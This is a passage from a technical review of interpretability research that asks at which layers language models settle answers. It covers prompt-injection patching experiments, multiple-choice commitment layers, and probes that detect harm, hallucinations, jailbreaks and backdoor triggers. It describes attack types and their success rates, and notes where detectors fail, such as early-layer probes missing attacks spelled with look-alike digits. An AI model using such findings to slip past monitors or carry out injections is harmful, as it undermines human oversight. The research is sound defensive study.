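The change across layers is even sharper for plain addition. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, gave the 32-layer Llama-3-8B sums of numbers up to 999 and copied states from one sum into another. Through layer 16, copying the last token's state never transferred the answer, while copying all the other tokens' states transferred it about 99% of the time. From layer 17 on, copying the last token's state always transferred the answer and copying the others almost never did. Switching off attention from layer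 17 onwards reduced accuracy to about zero, but switching it off from layer 18 onwards left it at 99.9% or higher.

Addition involves no detection, default answer or weighing of weak evidence, so a late rise in control at the last token can't be evidence for any of these. The rise marks the point at which the necessary information has reached the last token, but that information could be a finished answer or only the inputs needed to compute one. If layer 24 of Qwen3-4B held a dozen separate signs of an attack that a later layer had yet to combine, replacing the whole state would remove them all and flip the reply just as replacing a finished decision would.

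Researchers can narrow this down by also patching other positions. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, did so in three Llama models with pairs of prompts that differed only in a key word of the instruction. Replacing the states at that word in early layers, up to a fairly clear boundary, changed the answer. In the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the last token's state began to change the answer only shortly after that boundary. Different pieces of information can also reach the last token at different layers. When a Llama model computed which weekday comes a given number of days after another, the number reached the last token at layer 15 and the answer appeared there at about layer 18, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026).

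Wen and colleagues patched only the last token in their main experiments. Without matching results for the attack tokens, their curve can't show whether the model makes the decision at the last token or makes it while reading the attack and later copies it to the last token.

### Layer 24 as a point of leverage

To find out whether layer 24 produces the signal itself, Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven layers and replaced only the attention output or only the MLP output:

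| Layer replaced | Entire state | Attention output only | MLP output only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

At layer 24, neither part had nearly as large an effect as the entire state. Wen and colleagues conclude that the signal was already in the residual stream when it entered the layer, and they call layer 24 "a *leverage point*, not a *computation site*". The bottleneck test applies to the output of a particular component, and the most effective component they tested flipped 21.4% of replies, so the 90% figure doesn't show that the model has a late integrator.

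The decomposition doesn't rule out a late combining step either. The flip rate for the entire state climbs between layers 19 and 24, but the table has no layer between 16 and 24. An MLP or a group of attention heads in that gap could have a much larger effect. Flip rates also don't capture effects too small to reverse a reply. If attention and the MLP each moved the margin halfway to zero, replacing only one would flip no replies, while replacing both would flip them all. Wen and colleagues could test this by replacing both outputs at once, leaving the incoming stream unchanged, and reporting the margin.

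Layer 24 is barely a peak. In the table, it beats layer 28 by one reply out of 84 and the last layer by two. The curve rises once and then stays high, as expected if the last token keeps what it has received. The main reason to single out layer 24 comes from the prompts the model sometimes obeyed. On these, even the complying average began to cause resistance at layers 28 to 32, so the effect there was less specific. Wen and colleagues treat the exact peak as noisy and prefer to describe a window of layers, which in Qwen3-4B runs from layer 24 to the end.

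The last-layer result also shows how much the reply depends on its first token. A patch in the last layer comes too late for attention to carry it to other positions, so it can only change which token the model writes first. It still flipped 74 of the 84 replies. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) notes that refusals tend to follow predictable patterns, so a few tokens are usually enough to recognise one. Whether the model breaks the rules in this experiment may therefore depend largely on whether its reply starts with something like "Sure" or "Sorry".

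This was less true when a harmless exchange came before the attack. The flip rate was 87.1% at layer 24 but only 48.4% at the last layer. A patch at layer 24 can also affect later tokens of the reply, because they can attend to the altered position, and this seems to have mattered in these conversations.

Wen and colleagues also found that replacing only a small part of the state produces most of the effect. The last token's vector in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 entries. They used principal component analysis to find the eight directions along which the complying and resistant states varied most, and applied only the part of the replacement along those directions. This flipped 81.0% of replies, compared with 90.5% for the full replacement. In a slightly different version of the test, eight learned directions flipped 85.7% of replies, while eight random directions of matched strength flipped 38.1%.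 Eight directions also recovered about 90% of the full effect in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

Wen and colleagues take this as a sign of a structured circuit. The finding is useful for monitoring or steering the model with little compute, but it is weak evidence of how the model reaches its decision. The margin between two possible first tokens depends on a single direction at the output, so one would expect a small number of directions near the end of any network, and the relay from the toy example would need just one.

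### Recognising an attack and obeying it

Although this control occurs late, a probe distinguished attacks from harmless queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, including the first. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model represents the attack long before it determines its response.

The probe and the patch measure different variables, however. The probe separates prompts with an attack from prompts without one, while the patch separates runs that obey an attack from runs that refuse it. A probe could therefore find every attack and still be useless for predicting which ones the model will obey. Because the experiments didn't follow one variable from recognition to action, the gap between layer 1 and layer 24 doesn't measure how long the model takes to act on an attack it has recognised.

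In a larger test, a probe at layer 1 perfectly separated attacks from ordinary queries in both the finished Qwen3-4B model and its base version, which had no instruction training. The base model still obeyed 65% of the attacks, while the finished model obeyed only 28%. Detection in early layers may also rely on little more than words typical of attacks. When some letters were replaced with similar-looking digits, a detector at layer 1 found only 13.3% of the attacks, while a detector at layer 24 found all of them.

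Wen and colleagues regard the strong detector at layer 24 as independent support for their account. It ranked a random attack above a random harmless query 99.3% of the time, compared with 88.8% for layer 1 and 89.2% for layer 36. But this detector, too, was trained to find attacks, including those that the model refuses. Its success shows that layer 24 represents attacks in a form that survives changes of spelling, and the match with the patching peak could be a coincidence. (Which layer makes the best detector for other tasks is a separate question.)

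Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, show how much detecting an attack can differ from detecting whether it succeeded. They tested five existing methods on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each. The table shows how often two of the methods ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt, separately for successful and failed attacks.

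| Method and model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe for the presence of an injection, Qwen | 63.7% | 89.8% |
| Probe for the presence of an injection, Gemma | 82.1% | 98.0% |
| Attention to the untrusted text, Qwen | 94.9% | 69.1% |
| Attention to the untrusted text, Gemma | 88.7% | 63.6% |

The presence probe did better on failed attacks, perhaps because an obvious attack is easy both to recognise and to refuse. The attention score did better on successful attacks. It measures how strongly selected heads at the last token attend to the untrusted text, so it may reflect information moving from the attack to the place where the model answers. The evidence is only correlational, since successful and failed attacks also differ in wording and type. Gupta and Tembey also report that a detector from another project, BASIS, detected injections perfectly, but its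 score ranked successful attacks above failed ones only 70.7% of the time. Probes trained directly on success averaged 95.3%.

A probe for the outcome itself would allow a fairer comparison with the patching curve. Two studies trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, using harmless conflicts between an operator's and a user's instructions, such as different demands about length or format. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found that, from about layer 10, probes at the last prompt token predicted well which instruction the model would follow. That is earlier than Wen and colleagues' patches took effect in any of their models, which suggests that probes can read outcomes early too.

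Part of this early signal may come from the type of conflict, because models follow some kinds of instruction much more readily than others. To check this, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, used a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the prompt and which side gave which instruction. It predicted the outcome with 80% accuracy. A probe would therefore have to exceed 80% to show that the model's state contained more than these surface features, and their best probe reached 97%, at layer 26.

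Balp-Straffon and colleagues also controlled the outcome fairly early. Adding a vector at layer 12 while the model generated its reply raised the share of intelligible replies that followed the operator from 13.2% to 53.0%. The vector was the average of four probe directions, one for each type of conflict. The direction that best separated the outcomes in these tests raised the share only to 15.6%, so a direction that predicted an outcome well did not necessarily control that same outcome. Layer 12 is at 38% depth, earlier than any layer at which Wen and colleagues found a meaningful effect. The models and tasks differ, but Wen and colleagues may have found no early control partly because they replaced only one token's state, and only once.

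### Disguised attacks

The disguised attacks provide the best evidence that different signals converge. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could perfectly distinguish the states for these attacks from those for direct attacks at every layer. At layer 1, the two groups of states were eight to nine times as far apart as the states for runs that complied with direct attacks and runs that resisted them.

Even so, at layer 30, the average state from direct attacks the model had resisted flipped 96.5% of the disguised attacks. Neither a random vector nor the average state from successful disguised attacks flipped any. The average state from harmless queries flipped 42.1%, probably because it made the model start an ordinary customer service reply.

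This supports a shared bottleneck in that one late intervention works for attacks that look very different in earlier layers. But the intervention replaces the last token's entire state, erasing most of what distinguished the attacks there. So although the same vector can stop both types, each may produce compliance through different components. To test convergence, researchers would have to find a component that normally carries the signal for both types, block it, and check whether the model stops obeying both.

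### Varied wording, indirect injections and agents

The flip rates fell sharply when the attacks' wording varied more. Wen and colleagues took 300 attacks from two public collections, used half to calculate a new resistant average, and tested it on 90 attacks from the other half that Qwen3-4B had obeyed. The flip rate again peaked at layer 24, but at only 12.2%. The average from the customer service experiment produced a slightly higher rate, 18.9%, so a mismatch between the average and the test attacks doesn't explain the drop.

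The effect's late location therefore held up better than its size, as expected if the location follows from how transformers are built. The low flip rate is more informative. Even at the last layer, where the replacement fully determines the odds for the first token, only 10% of replies flipped. So for most of these attacks, the averaged state did not produce an opening that led to a refusal. Resistant replies to varied attacks may start in many ways, and averaging their states could obscure those differences.

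Two collections with more uniform wording gave higher flip rates, as did a set of 600 indirect injections, which Wen and colleagues placed in simulated search results. The table compares the resistant average with a random vector at the same layer:

| Attacks that the model had obeyed | Layer 24: resistant average | Layer 24: random vector | Layer 36: resistant average | Layer 36: random vector |
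| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA (23) | 69.6% | 13.0% | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Gandalf (44) | 65.9% | 31.8% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Indirect injections (150) | 28.7% | – | 43.3% | 43.3% |

At the last layer, a random vector produced the same flip rate as the resistant average in all three cases. For the indirect injections, even the average of complying runs flipped 43.3%. Almost any change to the first token was apparently enough to derail many replies, so a raw flip rate from a late layer means little without a random vector for comparison.

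Wen and colleagues attribute the poor result for indirect injections to the average they used. The search results covered 300 topics, and differences in topic may have obscured the difference between obeying and resisting. In a separate pilot with 44 successful indirect injections, the average from direct attacks flipped 95.5% of them at layer 24, compared with 15.9% for the pilot's own average. A clean refusal state can therefore also stop indirect injections. As with the disguised attacks, this result shows that the intervention transfers, but it doesn't explain how the model came to obey the injections.

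The effect largely disappeared in settings where one token matters less. With Mistral-7B as a tool-using agent, probes starting at the first layer perfectly separated poisoned tool results from clean ones. Probes were much weaker at predicting whether the model would obey, and no single-token patch did better than a random vector. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its network for each token, the flip rate reached 6%, compared with 4% for a random vector.

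When Qwen3-4B reasoned step by step before answering, the peak fell to 21%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the decision then spreads over the reasoning text. But in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a probe on the first reasoning token predicted surprisingly well whether a model would eventually refuse a request. So the outcome may be largely predictable before the reasoning starts, even if replacing one token's state is no longer enough to change it.

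## The layer at which multiple-choice answers settle

The prompt-injection experiments measured at which layers a researcher could change a model's answer. Another approach is to read the model's provisional choice after every layer. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions. It found that the eventual answer usually becomes the model's top choice at one layer, somewhere between 56% and 80% of the way through the model, and concluded that the model commits to its answer there.

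The jump is real, but most of the models do not fully commit to an answer at that layer. In Llama, roughly half of the provisional answers on one dataset still changed afterward. The study also tracked only the answer letters, and models seem to select an option before matching it to its letter.

### Ranking four letters after every layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Granite-3.3-2B on 100 questions from each of four datasets. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, QASC requires combining facts, and MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA cover academic subjects. Every question had four options, and the prompt ended with an opening bracket, so the next token should be a letter. After each layer, the researchers applied the logit lens to the last position and ranked the four letters by score.

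They then took the letter that the model finally chose for each question and calculated its average rank at every earlier layer:

r(ℓ) = average rank, after layer ℓ, of the letter that wins at the last layer

A letter with no advantage has an average rank of 2.5, and r reaches 1 at the last layer by definition. The hard decision layer is the one with the largest drop, r(ℓ − 1) − r(ℓ). (The paper's formula has these two terms the wrong way round, but its text makes the meaning clear.)

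| Model and dataset | Decision layer | Average rank, layer before → decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 18 of 32 | 2.54 → 1.52 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 18 of 32 | 2.72 → 1.97 | 25% | 45% | 59% |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 23 of 32 | 2.11 → 1.58 | 29% | 41% | 32% |
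| Mistral, CommonsenseQA | 20 of 32 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Granite, CommonsenseQA | 32 of 40 | 2.45 → 1.73 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Answers settled at the same layer on all four datasets in Qwen and Mistral. On SuperGPQA, the layer moved by one in Granite and by five in Llama. Using three or five options instead of four made no difference to the layer in Qwen or Llama. The paper's claim that fine-tuning doesn't affect the layer is mostly right. Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on each dataset left it unchanged in seven of eight cases, but in Llama on SuperGPQA it moved from layer 23 to 18.

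The paper defines its accuracy columns in two ways. In one caption, they are averages over all layers before the decision layer and over all layers from it onwards. In another, which covers some of the same numbers, they are the values just before the decision layer and at it. Under the first definition, even a gradual rise in accuracy would produce a large gap between the columns. The ranks don't have this ambiguity, so they are better evidence of a sudden change.

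### How much changes after the jump

Some layer will always meet this definition, because even a gradual decline has a largest step. If the average rank fell evenly from 2.5 to 1 over Qwen's 36 layers, it would drop by about 0.04 per layer. The actual drop of 1.41 on CommonsenseQA is far larger, so Qwen's decline is concentrated at the selected layer. In Llama on MMLU-Pro, the largest drop is 0.75, and the average rank still has 0.97 to fall afterwards.

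Ranks can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the four letters' scores at first differ only by random amounts of about 0.1, and from some layer on, every layer adds 0.5 to the correct letter's score. That letter's rank jumps to 1 in a single layer, although its lead keeps growing at the same pace until the last layer. Reporting the margin between the letters' scores would show this steady growth.

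*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) shows that the apparent effect of removing layers can depend heavily on the measure used. When researchers removed deep layers from Llama-2-70B, its accuracy on question-answering tests held up until 40% to 50% of the layers were gone, then collapsed. The model's error in predicting ordinary text, measured after some retraining, grew slowly and continuously until at least 80% were gone.

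"Commitment" is a fair description of the Qwen data. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the final letter already ranked first at layer 25 for 99 of the 100 CommonsenseQA questions, and for at least about 93 on each of the other datasets. For Llama at layer 18, the same calculation shows a different letter ranked first for about a third of the questions on CommonsenseQA and QASC, and for between 47 and 61 of the 100 on MMLU-Pro.

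Many of these later changes were improvements. On three of the datasets, Llama's accuracy rose by another 14 to 17 percentage points after the decision layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that removing up to 44% of Llama's layers would leave its accuracy competitive, but by their own figures this would reduce its CommonsenseQA score from 80% to about 63%.

On SuperGPQA, Llama's accuracy instead fell from 41% to 32%. A difference of nine questions in 100 could be partly chance, but other studies have also found late layers that make answers worse. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) examined models whose prompts contained wrongly labelled examples. Switching off only the attention heads in late layers recovered almost as much accuracy as stopping the model early, so these heads seem to spread the false labels to the answer. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language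 Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that stopping at an intermediate layer often beats running the full model when the context is misleading. Llama's prompts contained no false examples, so its drop probably has another cause. Still, late layers can evidently overturn a correct answer that was already leading, which the commitment test rules out.

### Choosing an option and finding its letter

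A model could select the third option well before the logit lens shows a higher score for "C", because the lens can miss information that isn't yet encoded in the form the output matrix uses. The jump in that score may therefore mark the point where the model converts its choice into a letter.

The results for different labels fit this explanation. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal repeated the QASC questions with the labels 1 to 4 and i to iv. After layer 25, Qwen's accuracy was 70% with letters and 73% with ordinary numerals, but only 57% with Roman numerals. At the last layer it was 72%, 75% and 77%. Since Qwen's final accuracy was no lower with Roman numerals, they can't have made the questions harder to answer. Qwen probably needed more layers to produce the less familiar labels.

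*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) shows this delay more directly. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, Wiegreffe and colleagues copied the last token's state from a prompt whose correct answer was B into one whose correct answer was A. Copying it at layer 24 was enough to switch the model's final answer. In the logit lens, however, the largest increases for the chosen letter came only at layers 26 and 29. They conclude that finding nothing with the logit lens in earlier layers is uninformative.

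With the options labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo at first favoured A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right letters only at layer 29. One proposed explanation is that layer 24 encodes the position of the correct option and layer 29 the label at that position. The chosen letter's lead came mostly from a few attention heads, while the MLPs raised the scores of all four letters about equally. A component can look up a label in the prompt by passing information along, without weighing evidence.

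The model may choose an option before it reaches the position where it answers. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to predict the correct option. At the line break after the last option, the probes could already do this in the middle layers. When the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, these probes still identified the right option but no longer the right letter. At the answer position the pattern reversed, and the right letter became readable only in late layers.

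Wong and colleagues also tested whether the models use these early judgments. They took two prompts with different correct letters and copied a single "this option is correct" signal from one to the other, at the line breaks after the options, so that a wrong option in the second prompt carried the signal of a correct one. This recovered 75% to 87% of the score difference for that option's letter in Llama, and 38% to 45% in Qwen. The models therefore seem to evaluate each option where it appears and use the result later. Copying the probes' summary of the overall winner had almost no effect until the final bracket, so it is less clear that the models choose a single winner early.

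### The tuned lens as a partial remedy

The tuned lens reduces the logit lens's dependence on output form. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, add a learned translation for each layer:

logit lens: scores = output matrix × normalise(h)

tuned lens: scores = output matrix × normalise(A·h + b)

Here h is the vector after a given layer, and each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Belrose and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train A and b so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible. The matrix corrects for layers that represent the same information in different directions, and the vector accounts for what the remaining layers add on average.

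The choice of lens makes a large difference in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a sample text, but the tuned lens did. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. With the tuned lens, predictions tended to converge smoothly, and each layer improved on the one before. A late jump in the logit lens's predictions can therefore come from the lens itself.

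The remedy is only partial because the translation learns to predict the model's final output. It could use information that correlates with the answer before the model has used it, and so show an answer too early. Belrose and colleagues found some evidence against this in Pythia 410M, where the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens also tended to matter most to the model (a rank correlation of 0.89). The smooth convergence is also an average over many tokens, so it would appear even if each prediction settled suddenly but at a different layer.

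*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to tasks with a fixed set of answers. In Pythia-6.9B and three other models, the valid answers, such as A to D, became the top-ranked tokens within the first half of the network, but their order kept changing after that. On multiple-choice questions, the leading letter switched repeatedly, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On sentiment classification, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer, much like a default answer.

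These results favour steady revision over a hard decision, although they are average ranks over many questions, and an average can shift even if few individual answers do. Gupta and colleagues also copied the state at the answer position from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but after a point near the middle it answered "positive" or "negative". This confirms that the model fixes the set of possible answers first, but doesn't show when it chooses among them.

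### A sudden jump without answer letters

The best evidence for a sudden change comes from questions without answer options. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each answer, Rana averaged the last token's states across the questions where the model gave that answer. Rana then tested whether the state for a new question was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give.

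In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. The other three models had similar one-layer jumps at 62% to 71% of their depth. The jump is unlikely to be an artefact of the logit lens, because the method doesn't use the output matrix, and removing the output directions of all the answer names barely changed the late-layer results.

Rana also tried to correct wrong answers by shifting the state from the average for the model's answer towards the average for the right one. Before the jump, this worked in at most 1% of cases. At 90% depth it worked in 83% to 97%, compared with 2% to 4% for random shifts of the same size.

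Even here, the answer took several layers to settle. States for the same answer kept drawing closer together for about ten more layers. The two layer steps around the jump accounted for only 16% to 32% of the total change on a logarithmic scale, though an even spread would give 5% to 13%. The jump was also much smaller for questions about sports, the only ones whose answers weren't names.

Rana suggests that the answer may reach the last position only at the jump, in which case the jump would show when the answer arrives there, not when the model decides on it. The layer numbers are compatible with this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the jump is at layer 15 for factual answers and at layer 18 for letters. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Yan found that the last token's state controlled the answer to a sum from layer 17. These layers are close together even though the tasks are very different, which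 suggests that information reaches the last position at a common point. The model could be using the extra layers for letters to look up the label, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

### Steady refinement in the second half

Studies of how models use their depth mostly find a change near the middle, followed by gradual refinement. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose four stages. A model first joins tokens into words and names, then builds features, then turns them into predictions, and finally sharpens those predictions. Using the logit lens, they saw little progress towards the final prediction until about halfway through the model. They describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and say that several stages can overlap.

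Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. The damage was by far the worst at the first layer and, in some cases, the last. The researchers suggest that the later layers work like an ensemble, in which many components contribute to predicting the next token and none is essential.

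In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the output but had little effect on what the later layers computed. From about the middle onwards, the provisional prediction also moved steadily towards the final one. If late layers mostly adjust the answer independently of each other, they resemble the pure sum more than an integrator. These measurements cover whole layers, so a small circuit within them could still behave differently.

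Later layers can keep refining a prediction after the top answer stops changing. In GPT2-XL, *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) found that the top token tends to become fixed first, then the second-ranked token at a later layer, then the third. In reasoning models, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the probability of the answer rises through the middle layers and often increases sharply near the end, but it found no late-layer rule that holds for every task.

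The evidence from 2026 suggests that the answer arrives suddenly at the last position and is then revised, slightly in Qwen3-4B and substantially in Llama. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal only observed the layer where the answer arrives, so it is still unclear whether that layer does anything special. One could remove the attention and MLP outputs of Qwen's layer 25 separately and compare the damage with that from doing the same at layers 24 and 26. Measuring the effect on both the option the model picks and the letter it writes would show whether the layer helps to choose the answer or only to name it.

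## Harm and hallucination detectors that read a single layer

The logit lens shows which answer a model favours at each layer, but developers more often catch harmful requests or invented facts by training a probe on the model's internal states. If late layers combine scattered evidence, probes trained on those layers should do best, so comparing probes from every layer also helps test for late integration.

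Late layers mostly don't combine scattered feature signals into one detection decision. Probes for harm and for wrong answers tend to do best between about 45% and 80% of the way through the model, and slightly worse at the end. This counts against the idea that the evidence becomes readable only in the late layers. It is much weaker evidence about how the model itself decides, because a probe can combine signals that the model combines only later, or never.

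### What later layers can add

Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before. The states at all token positions, taken together, therefore can't gain information about the input as they pass through the model. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; H after layer ℓ + 1) ≤ I(Y; H after layer ℓ)

Here H is the full set of token states, Y is a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, and I measures how much information H contains about Y. The input text already contains all the information about Y that any later layer can contain.

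A single position can gain information from other positions. As in the prompt-injection experiments, the last token's activation contains no information about the request until attention brings it in, so a probe there must at first improve with depth, whatever else the model is doing.

Detectors differ in how many token positions they read. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an early experiment at Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons from a model's middle layer, but did not compare layers. Taking the highest activation anywhere in the prompt worked better on synthetic prompts, while reading only the last token worked better on a set labelled "human".

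A layer can also make information easier to read without adding any. Suppose an agent can pay one of two accounts, and the user has named one of them. Let a be +1 or −1 depending on which account the agent pays, and let u be +1 or −1 depending on which one the user named. The payment is unsafe if a and u differ. A linear probe compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, and no weighted sum of a and u separates the matching cases from the mismatched ones. But an MLP can compute

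mismatch = max(0, a − u) + max(0, u − a)

which is 0 if the accounts match and 2 if they differ. A linear probe after this MLP is always right, although the MLP has added no information.

Simple accumulation of evidence doesn't affect the probe this way. In the toy integrator, a linear probe placed before the late unit can do the integration itself and predict the final answer perfectly, by giving every feature the same weight and putting its cut-off between three and four features. A late integrator of this kind would leave probe accuracy flat across layers, so a peak in the middle can't rule it out. Accuracy would rise late only if the evidence reached the probed position late, or if late layers computed something that a weighted sum can't, such as the mismatch.

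### Unsafe actions by AI agents

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, measured how well probes detect harm at each layer of Qwen3-4B. Their detector reads trajectories, which are records of an agent's instructions, tool calls and results. They ran about 9,500 trajectories from six benchmarks through the unmodified model and trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe ones. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes.

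The score rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36, and was 79.0 at the last layer. The small drop may be partly luck, since layer 22 was the best of all the layers on the same validation data. The last 14 layers apparently add nothing for a single-layer probe, but it is less clear that they remove anything.

A larger detector that combines selected dimensions from every layer gave a similar result. It scored 86.2 with the whole model and 85.3 when it stopped at layer 22, while the layer-22 probe scored 80.7 on the test data. If one layer had gathered all the evidence in a readable form, adding the others should have helped little. But the larger detector has about 3 million trained parameters, compared with 5,121 for the probe, so some of its advantage may come from its size. Averaging several probes raised the score to 85.4.

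The probes also depended heavily on training on similar data. When Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training and then tested on it, the single-layer probe's average score fell from 80.7 to 62.6. On ATBench, the score fell from 93.5 to 59.8. They compared layers using benchmarks the probes had trained on, so the peak may partly show where each benchmark's style is easiest to detect.

The model also received only the trajectory and was not asked to judge whether the trajectory was safe. The late layers didn't need to produce a verdict, so even a model that does combine evidence in its late layers might not have done so here. The probes on vulnerable code had the same limitation.

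### Wrong answers to factual questions

Detectors of hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact, give similar results. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict whether a model answers a factual question correctly. Each network reads one layer's states at all the question tokens and, in one version, the answer tokens too. GPT-4o labeled the model's answers by comparing them with reference answers.

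The best detector for Qwen2.5-7B read a layer near layer 20 of 28. On the WebQuestions dataset, it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 87.7% of the time, and accuracy declined gradually in later layers. Accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and near layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B, where it fluctuated more.

Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the final layers discard signs of confidence that the model doesn't need for predicting the next token. This is possible, since information can be lost with depth, but they did not test it. Accuracy would also decline if the final layers kept these signs in a form that is harder for a small network to decode. The rise in accuracy before the peak can't come from new information, because the detector reads every position and so already has the whole text at layer 0. A large enough detector could in principle compute the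 remaining layers itself.

The detector also did well before the model had written anything, scoring 84.0% on WebQuestions from the question alone. It may therefore partly be detecting obscure or difficult questions. Most question-only detectors trained on one set of questions scored between 72% and 88% on the others, so they weren't only detecting quirks of one dataset.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, compared groups of layers in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, numbered from 0. They used SAEs to convert each layer's state into features, then measured the squared distance of those features from their average for factual answers. The gap in this distance between hallucinated and factual answers was close to zero through layer 22, grew 20.7-fold between layers 23 and 35, and then levelled off.

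Chen and colleagues describe this growth as a phase transition in which the model moves from a factual state to an erroneous one. But the measure also depends on the size of the activations. If every activation were 4.5 times larger, the squared distances would grow about 20-fold even if the two groups were no easier to tell apart.

Their detection results are more informative because a classifier can adjust for scale. They selected the features that most directly favoured the wrong answer over the right one, and trained a linear probe on them using answers from the HaluEval dataset. The table shows how often the probe ranked a random hallucinated answer above a random factual one, both on new HaluEval answers and on a second dataset, TriviaQA.

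| Layers | Features used | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–12 | 100 | 81% | 73% |
| 13 random layers | 100 | 83% | 76% |
| 23–35 | 100 | 93% | 80% |
| 29–41 | 100 | 88% | 78% |
| All 42 | 420 | 91% | 79% |

Layers 23 to 35 did as well as the whole model and somewhat better than the later group. But the two groups share seven layers, and Chen and colleagues did not test layers 36 to 41 alone. The HaluEval test had only 360 answers, so each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Their method of choosing features also puts early layers at a disadvantage, because it counts only a feature's direct effect on the output, and early features can act through later layers. The table is therefore good evidence that hallucinations can be detected before the last few layers, but it doesn't show where any detection decision happens.

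### Jailbreaks, backdoors and generated images

Other methods find signals at very different depths. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measured how unusual each layer's effect on the last prompt token is. They subtracted the state before the layer from the state after it, then compared this change with the changes for 200 ordinary prompts:

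score = ‖(change − average change) / standard deviation‖

The division is separate for each entry of the vector, and the vertical bars denote the length of the result.

Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, caused the largest anomalies in layers 0 to 5. Prompt injections did so in layers 9 to 25, which roughly fits the earlier finding that a prompt-injection detector in Qwen3-4B worked best at the causal peak. Backdoors, hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a trigger, mostly did so in later layers. Min and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern preliminary.

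The backdoor results are the most detailed. The table shows how often a random prompt with a trigger scored higher than one without, averaged over the layers in each third of the model. The last column gives the number of backdoors, out of 14, that were easiest to detect at a layer in the final third.

| Model | First third | Middle third | Final third | Best layer in final third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
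| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5% | 79.4% | 89.2% | 9 of 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8% | 82.7% | 95.5% | 11 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.0% | 72.2% | 87.2% | 10 of 14 |

This is consistent with late integration, at least outside Llama-3, but doesn't establish it. A backdoor usually makes the model begin its reply differently, and the late layers prepare the reply's first token. Preparing an unusual reply would therefore cause unusual changes in those layers even if the trigger were a single word and the model had no scattered evidence to combine.

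The early anomalies for jailbreaks are also compatible with probes that work best in middle layers. Min and colleagues' score measures what one layer changes, while a probe reads the accumulated residual stream. If a signal enters the stream at layer 3, a probe may still find it at layer 20.

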